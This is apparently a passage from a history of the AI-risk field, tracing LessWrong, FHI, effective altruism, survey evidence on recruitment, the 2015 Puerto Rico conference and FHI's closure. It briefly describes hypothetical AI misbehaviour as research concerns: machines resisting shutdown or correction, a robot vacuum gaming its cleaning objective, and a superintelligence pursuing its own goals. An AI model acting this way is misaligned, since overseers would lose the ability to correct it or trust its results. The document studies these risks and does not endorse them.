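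The timeline has its own bias, because Muehlhauser was looking for early versions of ideas he already knew from Yudkowsky and Bostrom. He labelled the plot of Ryan's 1977 novel with terms from a book that Bostrom hadn't yet published. Searching this way makes it easy to find forerunners and to credit them with more than they meant. He also ended the timeline at 1993, when Yudkowsky was about 14 and Bostrom about 20, so neither could have appeared as an originator. Another reader complained that he had left out the sceptics. When Muehlhauser asked for examples from before 1993, the reader answered that people seldom criticize an idea before it becomes popular.

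### Who was first

The table lists the earliest known statement of each argument, counting partial statements and fiction, and the main works in which Yudkowsky and Bostrom took it up.

| Argument | Earliest statements | Yudkowsky | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines could end human control | Butler 1863 | 2001 | 2002 |
| Intelligence explosion | Von Neumann 1949 (in part); Good 1959 | 2001, 2008 | 1998 |
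| Intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals | Good 1959 (implied) | 2001 | 2003; named it in 2012 |
| Different goals lead to the same subgoals | Good 1970 (in part); Ryan 1977 (fiction); Omohundro 2008 (general) | 2008 | Named it in 2012 |
| Human values are hard to specify | Williamson 1947 (fiction); Wiener 1960 | 2001, 2004, 2008 | 2003 |
| The paperclip machine | Wiener's bottle factory 1960 (similar) | | 2003 |

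Bostrom and Yudkowsky share credit for these arguments with earlier writers, who made the broadest claims well before them. Yudkowsky's strongest claim is to the first long attempt to treat the danger as an engineering problem, while Bostrom can claim the paperclip machine and the names of two central theses. They made most of the other arguments within a few years of each other, and were in conversation throughout.

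Effective altruism got its name in December 2011, too late to be the first source of any argument in the table. All of the arguments were already in print, though Bostrom had not yet named two of them. As late as 2012, Muehlhauser described the people around Giving What We Can as an audience for the arguments, many of whom had come to take them seriously.

In 1970 I. J. Good proposed an association to study the implications of ultraintelligent machines, and he hoped that people would have discussed the necessary safeguards thoroughly by 1980. The Singularity Institute did not open until 2000.

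## What drew people into working on AI risk

Before 2000, people could read about AI risk but had almost nowhere to work on it. In 1994, a college freshman who had read Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* began to worry about an AI takeover, but went into cryptography, assuming that plenty of smarter people would be working on AI, when in fact hardly anyone was. Persuading people to join the field and showing them how was therefore a contribution in itself.

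LessWrong is the community best known for drawing people into work on AI risk, and the evidence supports that reputation well for the years up to about 2014. After that, effective altruist organizations probably brought in more people, and progress in AI itself has since become a strong draw.

### From a blog about bias to AI safety

Sandberg describes *Overcoming Bias*, the blog that FHI counted among its outreach, as a forum for rationality, futures studies and other topics. AI was not its main subject. Yudkowsky's essays there, the Sequences, taught readers to treat a probability as a measure of their own uncertainty. On this view, a person can sensibly assign a probability to something that has never happened, such as an AI catastrophe.

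Readers also learned to multiply a risk's probability by what is at stake. With eight billion people alive, even a 1% chance of AI killing everyone means 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. Other essays warned against rejecting an idea just because it sounds strange. AI risk was a natural test case for these lessons because it had no track record, sounded like science fiction and could affect everyone.

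People could use the same method and still disagree, as Hanson and Yudkowsky did about how suddenly AI would improve. But readers who had learned to reason this way found it harder to dismiss AI risk without an argument.

In *Rat Traps*, a critical essay on rationalist blogs, Han recalls discovering LessWrong in 2015 and starting with the part of the Sequences on how to change your mind. He liked its mixture of science and the humanities, which reminded him of Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He credits Yudkowsky's step-by-step style with getting casual internet users to read about abstruse subjects. Han noticed that the rationalists were extremely concerned about AI, but he never joined the forum or went to a meetup, and he eventually lost interest. Most of the site's readers probably had a similar experience, so its traffic is a poor guide to how many people it recruited.

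The move to LessWrong in 2009 made it easier for readers to become participants, and good posts earned their writers a reputation. Han names Luke Muehlhauser and Katja Grace among the forum's top early writers. Muehlhauser later ran the Singularity Institute, and Grace went on to lead AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. A few early readers later started AI companies, so a simple count of recruits understates the forum's importance.

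Yudkowsky reached a different audience with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction published in instalments from 2010 to 2015. In it, Harry's adoptive father is a professor, and Harry investigates magic by experiment. Open Philanthropy illustrates how the story could draw people in with the example of someone who hears about it from a friend, reads the whole thing, and ends up spending a lot of time on LessWrong.

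Online readers then got to know each other at meetups and workshops. The Center for Applied Rationality ran workshops on thinking techniques and, with MIRI, others on AI risk for people with technical training. At the AI risk workshops, programmers who had only read about the problem could meet people who worked on it and might want to hire them.

Teaching people to think better was less successful than recruiting them. Many of the psychology experiments that had inspired the Sequences and similar writing failed to replicate, and by 2014 workshop attendees commonly said that the main benefit was the social life. This was disappointing for a school of reasoning, though the members of a new field also need to know each other.

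Long contact with rationalists didn't always persuade people to work on AI risk. In *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now*, Aaronson, a well-known theoretical computer scientist and the kind of recruit the field wanted, writes that 15 years earlier he shared most of the rationalists' interests and views but found them "bizarrely, inexplicably obsessed" with superhuman AI. He says that developments in AI changed his mind, and he now spends some of his time on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The rationalists may have prepared him to take those developments seriously, but by his own account their arguments alone hadn't persuaded him.

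### Books, student groups and career advice

According to Sandberg, Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). The project drew people in well before publication. A study group at FHI discussed the drafts and wrote papers alongside them, and the institute hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to do technical work on AI safety. Unlike a forum such as LessWrong, FHI could offer people a salary and an Oxford affiliation.

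Many people learned of Bostrom's ideas second-hand. The popular blog *Wait But Why*, which belonged to none of the three groups, published a long post on superintelligence that drew on Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, half as many people said they had been introduced to effective altruism or related ideas by the blog as by Giving What We Can.

80,000 Hours reached people who weren't looking for information about AI. Its typical reader wants a career that does good, finds the website, and learns that AI risk may be among the most important problems to work on. Four respondents to the 2020 survey found the site by searching online for something like "impactful careers". The organization also offered individual advice, and in 2017 it started a podcast.

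Like LessWrong, 80,000 Hours could make people want to work on AI risk, but it has since also begun connecting candidates with employers. It ran a census of people who wanted to work on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. It had shared the results of an earlier, broader survey with more than 150 organizations and individuals who were hiring or looking for co-founders.

Student groups had good timing, since the median respondent to the 2020 survey was 20 when they first heard of effective altruism or a related set of ideas. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, the opening post of a series on the survey's results, Rose estimates that university groups accounted for 65% to 75% of the influence of all effective altruist groups, and that those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone accounted for 40% to 55%. The groups at these four universities may have been unusually good at persuading students,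 or the universities may have had more students whom Open Philanthropy would later consider promising.

### What people in the field credited

The 2020 survey is the most detailed evidence on recruitment, but its sample favours effective altruism. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, mostly on the advice of contacts in fields such as technical AI safety, pandemic prevention and community-building, and 217 responded. Some of those contacts worked at organizations the survey asked about. The survey took about three hours to answer, and each respondent received $200 or a donation to a charity of their choice.

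Respondents to the *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) were much more involved in effective altruism than people who took the EA Survey, a larger questionnaire open to the whole movement. Of the Open Phil respondents, 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one, and 61% had studied at one of 15 top universities. Someone who went straight from LessWrong into an AI safety job, with little contact with effective altruists, was probably less likely to be invited to take the survey.

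Open Philanthropy was also looking for people whose careers it had first noticed, or had come to see as much more valuable, since mid-2017. Rose thinks most of the influences in the data are from 2015 to 2018. The survey is therefore a poor guide to the years before 2015, when LessWrong had fewer competitors.

Open Philanthropy asked what had "significantly increased your expected positive impact on the world", compared with people of similar ability and background, such as siblings or classmates. Respondents named four factors of their own, then rated a list of 34 organizations, writings and meeting places and picked the three most helpful. None of these questions was specifically about AI risk, and some respondents worked on other problems.

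Seven influences did well however the analysts measured them:

- 80,000 Hours
- the Centre for Effective Altruism
- local and university effective altruist groups
- FHI
- Bostrom's writing
- Yudkowsky's writing
- the writing of Peter Singer, a philosopher whose arguments about giving helped inspire effective altruism

LessWrong was in a second tier with the Center for Applied Rationality and OpenAI. All three ranked near the top on some measures and much lower on others.

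That result understates LessWrong's influence, because Open Philanthropy told respondents to count Yudkowsky's essays separately from the forum. Someone who came to AI risk by reading the Sequences on LessWrong would have credited Yudkowsky. If the two count as one contributor, the rationalists clearly belong in the top tier. Counting FHI and Bostrom together strengthens Oxford's position in the same way. But effective altruism has four of the seven top entries, so it still leads when each community counts as one contributor. That lead is expected, since an effective altruist funder chose the sample.

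In respondents' ratings, no single influence received more than 10% of the total credit. Even without grouping the influences, this shows that no one source was mainly responsible between 2015 and 2018. The highest-rated items scored only about 40 times as high as the lowest, whereas Rose and a colleague had thought before the survey that a few efforts might be more than 100 times as influential as the rest.

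Personal contact mattered a great deal. Among the people, organizations, writings, and groups or forums that respondents named as most important to them, specific people they had dealt with directly got about 30% of the credit. Organizations got about 40%, writings 15%, and groups and forums 10%. More than half of all the factors respondents named, such as a supportive family or their own altruism, had no clear connection to effective altruism or the rationalists.

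Personal contact was also the most common way people first heard about the ideas. Another person played some part in 79 of the 217 introductions, but no individual's name came up more than twice. The movement seems to have spread more through many ordinary friendships than through a few gifted recruiters. LessWrong and the Harry Potter story accounted for a somewhat larger share of first introductions than in the EA Survey, which suggests they mattered more for people close to work on AI risk than for effective altruists in general.

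Bostrom's work was among the top influences on respondents overall, but it introduced fewer of them to the ideas than classes at school or university did, which accounted for only about 4%. Many people probably read *Superintelligence* after a friend, a blog or a student group had already interested them in the subject, and the book may then have persuaded them to take AI risk seriously.

Some recruits had more than one route into AI risk work. Thirteen respondents said they had discovered two of these communities independently, such as LessWrong and GiveWell, and learned only later that they were connected. Open Philanthropy hadn't asked about this directly, so the real number was probably much higher. Without LessWrong, some of its recruits would still have arrived by another route, perhaps a year or two later.

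The groups that draw people into the field can also put people off. Ten of the 34 items on Open Philanthropy's list had links to the rationalists, and respondents tended to feel more negatively about those than about the rest. The survey covers only people who stayed, so it can't show how many read a few posts on LessWrong, disliked the tone and went to work on something else.

### How the routes changed

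The EA Survey, which is run by the research organization Rethink Priorities and open to anyone in the movement, shows changes over a longer period. In 2020, 1,912 people answered the question "Where did you first hear about Effective Altruism?" Respondents can also select several factors that were important for getting involved.

| Route | First heard of EA this way, mid-2010s | 2024 | Important for getting involved, 2014 | 2024 |
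|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 39.1% (2014) | Under 10% | 44.1% | About 20% |
| 80,000 Hours | 3–5% | 15.8% | About 20% | 59.2% |
| Personal contact | About 15% | 17.9% | About 30% | 45% |
| Local or university groups | 3% | About 8% | About 10% | 30.6% |

LessWrong was the largest source of introductions to effective altruism in 2014, but 80,000 Hours overtook it within a few years. 80,000 Hours advertised the survey to its own readers, which inflates its share. Excluding the people it referred lowers its 2024 figures to 11.5% for first hearing about effective altruism and 53.2% for getting involved, but it is still the factor that most people called important for getting involved.

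These survey questions are about effective altruism, and many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare. The figures also leave out people who came to AI risk through LessWrong without joining the movement, so the survey probably understates LessWrong's share of AI safety recruits in both the early and later years.

LessWrong's smaller share of recruits to effective altruism doesn't mean that it brought in fewer people. Its activity was growing while its share fell, but other routes into the movement grew faster. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum, reports that most measures of activity rose four- or fivefold between 2017 and 2024.

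The survey's categories also split the rationalists' influence between two sites. In 2024, 8.4% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through *Astral Codex Ten*, the blog of Scott Alexander, who became well known on LessWrong. Adding LessWrong's share brings the total close to that of 80,000 Hours. But many of the blog's readers had reached the survey through it, and excluding them lowers the blog's share to 4.6%. The blog was a more common starting point for people on the edges of the movement than for those deeply involved in it.

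The newer routes reached different people. In 2024, 23.7% of men and 11.3% of women said LessWrong had been important in getting them involved. Women were more likely than men to have first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours, a local group or someone they knew. If the field had recruited only through LessWrong, it would have been smaller and even more male.

### Four waves of researchers

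Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, divides the people in the field into four waves. He warns that the list rests on intuition and gossip, but it is useful for dating changes in the field.

| Wave | When they entered | People Ngo names |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Set up the early institutions and ideas before about 2015 | Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson, Scott Alexander, Shane Legg |
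| Old guard | Joined or supported the founders before about 2015 | Paul Christiano, Chris Olah, Andrew Critch, Oliver Habryka |
| Safety scalers | About 2015 to 2020 | Miles Brundage, Beth Barnes, Rohin Shah, Ngo himself |
| Newcomers | Since about 2020 | Leo Gao, Marius Hobbhahn, Jesse Hoogland |

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson knew each other from 1990s mailing lists before LessWrong existed, and they created the places where others would gather, so LessWrong can't have recruited most of the founders.

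The case for LessWrong's influence is strongest for the people who became interested in AI risk earliest. 80,000 Hours didn't exist until late 2011 and *Superintelligence* until 2014, so someone who became interested in 2010 had few other places to go. Lightcone Infrastructure recalls that even in 2017 it was almost impossible to learn the field from public writing, and that people depended on talking to a few researchers, mostly around MIRI and Christiano. LessWrong and its meetups were an obvious way to reach them. No survey asked this small group how they became interested, so the case rests on the lack of alternatives and on the 2014 EA Survey.

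Ngo dates the next change to 2014 and 2015, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, researchers met at a conference in Puerto Rico, OpenAI was founded, and effective altruists started seriously urging people to work on AI. The 2020 survey covers this period best. Its results favour effective altruist organizations and show Bostrom and Yudkowsky as the most influential writers on AI. Ngo wonders whether effective altruism's "takeover" of AI safety changed the kind of person the field attracted and drove away people who could have founded it. He offers this as only one possible explanation, and another is that founders always look more impressive than the people who build on their work.

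LessWrong kept recruiting in these years, but it became more useful to people who were already interested. Its team opened the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research, partly so that newcomers could learn without knowing the right people. Lightcone Infrastructure estimates that learning enough to contribute took more than 200 hours of reading in 2017, if it was possible at all, and 20 to 30 hours by 2020. Lightcone is assessing its own work here, but researchers have given similar accounts. Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, said a 2018 forum guide to Christiano's ideas was a major factor in his decision to work on them.

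The evidence about the newcomers is thinner and mixed. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing, in effect, that MIRI expected humanity to fail and should aim to "die with dignity". Researcher John Wentworth later wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if most people who entered alignment over the following year did so mainly because of that post. Several had told him that they hadn't realized how bad things looked, or had assumed that MIRI had the problem under control. Wentworth based this on occasional conversations, and as a regular LessWrong writer he was especially likely to meet its readers.

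ChatGPT came out the same year. Lightcone Infrastructure lists it, along with Yudkowsky's writing, among the causes of a surge in LessWrong's traffic that peaked in 2023. That makes it hard to separate the forum's influence from the effect of the technology. By 2025 Lightcone counted 4.2 million users, far more than could have gone into AI safety.

Many students can now find AI safety through a supervisor or a course, without first joining a movement. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety research becoming more common in ordinary computer science departments as the idea of transformative AI becomes more mainstream. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard's Kempner Institute, called it a very hot topic with no shortage of students.

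80,000 Hours is still the leading organized recruiter, at least within effective altruism. In the 2024 EA Survey, it had introduced 24.6% of the most recent joiners to the movement. But none of these sources shows what share of new AI safety researchers came through effective altruism.

The AI safety field has become crowded. Applications to MATS, a research fellowship that pairs early-career people with mentors in the field, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. MATS (2026) analysed the roughly 2,200 people who applied for its summer 2026 programme, about 120 of whom received offers. References from AI safety organizations predicted selection better than other references, so connections within the field still helped applicants. The main findings are about selection, not how applicants first heard of AI risk.

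LessWrong may deserve more credit for a few dozen early researchers than later recruiters do for hundreds of applicants, because in 2010 there was often nobody else who would have done a recruit's work. Persuading one more person to apply to MATS today may only change which of two good candidates gets the place.

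## How AI risk gained academic standing

A student or programmer could read LessWrong and decide to work on AI risk without asking anyone, but professors, grant committees and civil servants had reputations to protect. FHI's main claim to credit is that it gave them a respectable way to take AI risk seriously. The evidence for this is good for the period from about 2008 to 2015. However, FHI needed help from some of the best-known AI researchers to win over their colleagues.

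### What an Oxford address made possible

Academics can cite a university press book without having to justify the choice. When Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google revised their standard AI textbook for its 2010 edition, they discussed Yudkowsky's proposals for a friendly AI and cited his chapter in the Oxford University Press book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. As the book's co-editor, Bostrom had helped get Yudkowsky's ideas into a form that textbook authors would cite.

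Yudkowsky also spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, which Sandberg considers a milestone in building an academic community around such dangers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI for a Cambridge handbook. Ough sees their joint work as a symbol of Yudkowsky's unorthodox ideas entering academia.

Officials also found it easier to invite an Oxford researcher than a blogger. In November 2014 the British government's chief scientific adviser published a report with a chapter by FHI's Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord on existential risk from new technologies. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015. Sandberg names eight FHI researchers who were invited to present to the British parliament, though some worked on pandemics or other subjects.

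In its early years, FHI needed academic respectability, so its researchers had to write papers that outsiders on the university's appointment panels would understand. They also sometimes took on less relevant subjects to bring in funding. Sandberg quotes someone from the institute who explained on LessWrong that, without enough private donations, FHI had to "chase academic funding pots".

### Who paid for FHI

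Sandberg estimates that from 2005 to 2016 about 60% of FHI's funding came from the Oxford Martin School, the part of the university that James Martin's donation created, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. These figures suggest that effective altruists and LessWrong readers were not FHI's main funders in that period, which supports counting Oxford as a separate contributor.

| Funder | Amount | Years |
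|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, initial grant and extensions | £1.3 million | 2006–2012 |
| Oxford Martin School, technology programme | £1.2 million | 2012–2014 |
| Amlin | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 |
| Private individuals | £0.76 million | Before 2016 |

These sums total about £4.2 million. They evidently leave out two 2015 awards: $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, and €2 million from the European Research Council. Adding them would bring the Martin School's share below half, but neither funder was an effective altruist or rationalist organization.

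Some of the private money may have come from LessWrong. *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists posts on the forum in 2012, 2013 and 2014 about whether to donate to FHI, the last of them an appeal by an FHI researcher. Even if LessWrong readers gave all the private donations, they funded only about a fifth of the institute. Amlin's money paid for research unrelated to AI, on whether insurers were endangering themselves by all relying on the same catastrophe models.

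FHI received large effective altruist grants only after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had made it famous, starting with £1.6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017. The institute and the book could therefore have existed without the movement's money. The movement's people are harder to separate from FHI, since Ord was working there when he co-founded Giving What We Can.

### From a chapter to a bestseller

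In January 2011, FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI, where attendees received an early draft of the book that grew out of Bostrom's chapter on AI. Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke there. Bostrom could therefore test his arguments on people who were trying to build the machines he was writing about, more than three years before Oxford University Press published the book in 2014.

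In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked how machines might become far more intelligent than people, how quickly this could happen and whether anyone could control the result. He argued that a machine with a large enough lead might be able to shape the future according to its own goals, so people would have to work out how to control such a machine before one existed. He examined possible solutions, such as confining the machine or having it learn human values, and explained how each might fail.

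Bostrom opened *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows who decide to find an owl's egg and raise the owl to help them build nests. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, thinks they should first work out how to tame an owl. The others go looking for an egg anyway, and Bostrom leaves the story unfinished. Ough attributes part of the book's success to Bostrom's skill at storytelling.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly. Sam Altman, who had just taken over the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of the time, reportedly considered it an important work. Parfit's opinion would have mattered more to Oxford philosophers than Musk's, and Musk's support later became a liability. When FHI closed, the *Guardian*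 described Bostrom in its headline as an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher".

People on LessWrong noticed how much attention Bostrom's book was getting. In a discussion there soon afterwards, one commenter credited Yudkowsky with founding a research organization and popularizing its mission, but thought most of the recent coverage was probably due to Bostrom and his book. This was one person's impression, but it is more credible because the commenter was defending Yudkowsky's record at the time.

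Bostrom's book also came out at a good time, and might have found far fewer readers in 2009. Neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, had been improving quickly since 2012, and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Journalists already had reasons to write about where AI was heading.

### The Puerto Rico conference

Billionaires had praised the argument about AI risk, but AI researchers had not necessarily accepted it. A private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015 did the most to change their attitude. The Future of Life Institute, founded less than a year earlier by the physicist Max Tegmark and others, organized the conference.

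The Future of Life Institute had friends in FHI, the rationalist community and effective altruism, but was not part of any of them. CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*, a Cambridge University account, names Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as joint organizer of the Puerto Rico conference and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as its funder. The Cambridge centre's first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been FHI's administrator. FHI gets some credit for the conference if the work of its former staff and friends counts as its own, but other people did most of the organizing.

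AI researchers came to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico partly because leaders of their own profession invited them. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific committee, including Russell, Norvig, DeepMind's three founders, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the president of the field's main international conference. None of them worked for FHI, MIRI or an effective altruist organization.

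The organizers also made it easy to attend without endorsing anything. They kept journalists out and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission. The official title was "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", and the early sessions covered jobs, law and how to build human-level AI. The session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" did not come until late on the second full day. Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman gave talks, and Yudkowsky, Vernor Vinge and Shane Legg of DeepMind joined the panel discussion. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who had been writing to mailing lists twenty years earlier, were now addressing the people who ran AI laboratories.

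*Slides online from The Future of AI*, a LessWrong post published shortly after the conference, welcomed "another extraordinary year for AI risk concerns going mainstream". The writer was pleased to see so many famous names alongside those forum members already knew.

### What the open letter committed people to

On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* listed Hawking, Musk, Norvig, DeepMind's founders and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, among the signatories. *AI Magazine*, the journal of the main American association of AI researchers, reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). By then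 it had nearly 7,000 signatures, many of them, according to an editor's note, from the association's Fellows, who are chosen for their distinction as researchers.

Not all of the signatories believed that AI could wipe out humanity. The letter mentions "potential pitfalls" but not extinction or superintelligence, and someone who cared only about the safety of driverless cars could sign it sincerely. LeCun, who signed it, later became one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI threatens human survival.

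The research agenda that accompanied the letter was more specific. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, began with subjects that few researchers would find strange, such as unemployment, legal liability and autonomous weapons. They then applied the same four headings to present-day systems and to much more capable ones:

- Verification: did the builders build the system right?
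- Validity: did they build the right system?
- Security: can outsiders manipulate it?
- Control: if the builders got it wrong, can they still fix it?

This arrangement made AI risk look like an extension of ordinary engineering. Russell and colleagues used an example from the Russell and Norvig textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can do well by emptying its bag and cleaning up the same dirt again. A more powerful machine could follow its instructions just as literally and do far more damage. They included the argument that machines would resist being switched off under the heading of control.

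"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" argued that some research was justified even if readers doubted that superintelligent machines were coming soon. It said that few researchers would confidently call the chance negligible, and that a small chance is enough to justify some research, just as a small chance of fire justifies insuring a house. It also noted that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

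FHI contributed directly to this document through Daniel Dewey, one of its three authors, whom FHI had hired in 2012 to work on AI safety. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) also listed the technical agenda and part of the organizing among its activities.

Musk soon gave $10 million for a research programme run by the Future of Life Institute, which AAAS's *The Future of AI* (2016) describes as covering economics and ethics as well as AI safety. FHI's $1.8 million came from the programme's first round of grants. A computer scientist persuaded by the arguments could now apply for a grant to work on them, and could point to the letter if colleagues thought the subject was odd.

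In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) calls the Puerto Rico conference a "landmark event" and lists research groups that AI researchers and their allies set up between 2014 and 2017. Belfield worked at the Cambridge centre that had helped organise the conference, so his praise is not impartial. His list also includes groups concerned mainly with fairness and discrimination, one of which began in December 2014, before the conference took place. The conference probably deserves credit for some of the groups, particularly those that study the control of advanced AI.

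### Stuart Russell

Russell mattered because AI researchers, many of whom had learned the subject from his textbook, couldn't dismiss him as an outsider. In September 2013 he gave the keynote at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that FHI hosted in Oxford. He helped organize the Puerto Rico conference, gave the opening talk on the long-term future of AI, and afterwards was the first author of the research agenda. In August 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which gave doctoral students a place to study AI safety in one of the world's leading computer science departments.

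In 1998 Russell had proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone's behaviour and infers what that person wants. The 2015 agenda suggests this as a way to give machines human values without writing them all down. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had explained at length why writing them down would fail, and Russell could offer computer scientists a related problem that they already knew how to work on.

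Russell might have taken up the subject without any of the three groups. The field's leaders were already discussing it by February 2009, when Horvitz and Selman led a meeting on the long-term future of AI for the American association. According to the summary that Russell and colleagues quote, most participants doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen but agreed that more research on keeping complex systems predictable would be valuable. Horvitz and Selman later served on the Puerto Rico committee. This suggests that AI researchers would eventually have taken up the subject by themselves. But the letter came six years after that meeting, and *Superintelligence* was published near the end of that period.

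### What the book owed to Yudkowsky

A defender of Yudkowsky can object that Bostrom won academic standing for ideas that were largely Yudkowsky's. *Superintelligence* partly supports this objection. Bostrom cites Yudkowsky's work repeatedly and devotes a substantial part of one chapter to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for giving an AI good goals. In the acknowledgements he thanks Yudkowsky for comments and discussions, and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, for especially detailed comments. But he also thanks dozens of other people, including Russell, Hassabis, Musk and Robin Hanson, so Yudkowsky was one important influence among many.

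The two institutes also worked together while Bostrom finished the book. *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* records a week-long mathematics workshop that MIRI led at FHI in November 2013 and another joint workshop in July 2014. FHI's Stuart Armstrong then wrote a paper with Yudkowsky and two other MIRI researchers on corrigibility, which means designing machines that don't resist correction.

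MIRI's influence is even clearer in the 2015 research agenda from Puerto Rico. Russell, a leading computer scientist, and his colleagues cite seven works by MIRI's Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, some with co-authors, and only two by Bostrom. They relied on MIRI mostly for unsolved mathematical problems, such as how a machine could trust a successor it had designed, and on *Superintelligence* for the wider argument and its survey of possible solutions.

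Yudkowsky and MIRI deserve to share the credit for academic acceptance with Bostrom. Yudkowsky had been making the argument in public since 2001, but for most of that time very few professors had responded. Bostrom got professors to read it. Yudkowsky also made Bostrom's book stronger, and Bostrom probably helped MIRI's mathematics reach Russell's agenda sooner.

### What AI researchers thought

Many AI researchers read or heard about the argument and rejected it. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Sandberg recalls practitioners doubting that there was any real science in AI safety. FHI's staff responded by publishing at technical conferences. In one 2016 paper, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind examined how people could interrupt a learning machine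 without teaching it to avoid interruptions.

FHI also tried to measure what researchers believed. Sandberg credits the institute with pioneering systematic surveys of experts on the future of AI. It was early, but Seth Baum and two colleagues had already questioned people at a 2009 conference. FHI's first survey covered only attendees of its own 2011 event, who were not typical of the field.

Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent thought there was an even chance of machines matching people at most jobs by the 2040s. On average, respondents put the chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. But only 170 of the 549 people they contacted replied, and many of those had been to conferences on human-level AI or its philosophy, which people who think such machines are impossible seldom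 attend.

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence, as Nick Bostrom's book defined it, to arrive. Of the 80 who answered, 92.5% thought it was more than 25 years away or would never arrive. Etzioni concluded that experts did not consider it a threat. Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe, who soon after started FHI's programme on AI governance, replied that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. A researcher could expect it in 40 years and still want to start preparing now.

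The best evidence from this period is a 2016 survey by Katja Grace, Dafoe, Owain Evans and others, carried out partly at FHI. They wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, rather than only those with a special interest in the subject. About a fifth, or 352 people, replied. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Almost half wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and only 12% wanted a lower one.

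Two years after *Superintelligence*, Grace and her colleagues also showed machine learning researchers Russell's argument that a highly capable machine with slightly wrong goals could be very dangerous. About 70% of those who replied agreed that it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but most of them thought that working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI.

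A low response rate makes the results less reliable, since people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. Sandberg himself thinks the surveys are better evidence of researchers' attitudes than of when advanced AI will arrive. The surveys also helped people argue for more work on AI risk, because an official who wondered whether only one philosopher was worried could look up what several hundred machine learning researchers had said.

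### The end of the institute

Oxford gave FHI its standing but eventually closed it. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that Oxford's philosophers wanted papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted ideas that could improve the world. FHI's staff complained of delays, and one small grant took 308 emails to process after the university had approved it. University administrators had complaints too. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that FHI suffered constantly and heavily for being uncooperative, and Sandberg admits that it put too little effort into university politics.

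FHI's reputation also suffered. In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had sent to the Extropians mailing list in 1996 and apologized for it. Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere. According to Bostrom, the university later said it was closing FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that the email had played no part in the decision.

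By then AI risk no longer depended on FHI for its standing. The governance team had left in 2021 to become an independent organization, and former staff were working in AI companies, think tanks and government. Ough thinks that AI governance would have developed without FHI, but that the world would have noticed the danger later and had fewer experts. This is plausible, though Ough admires the institute.

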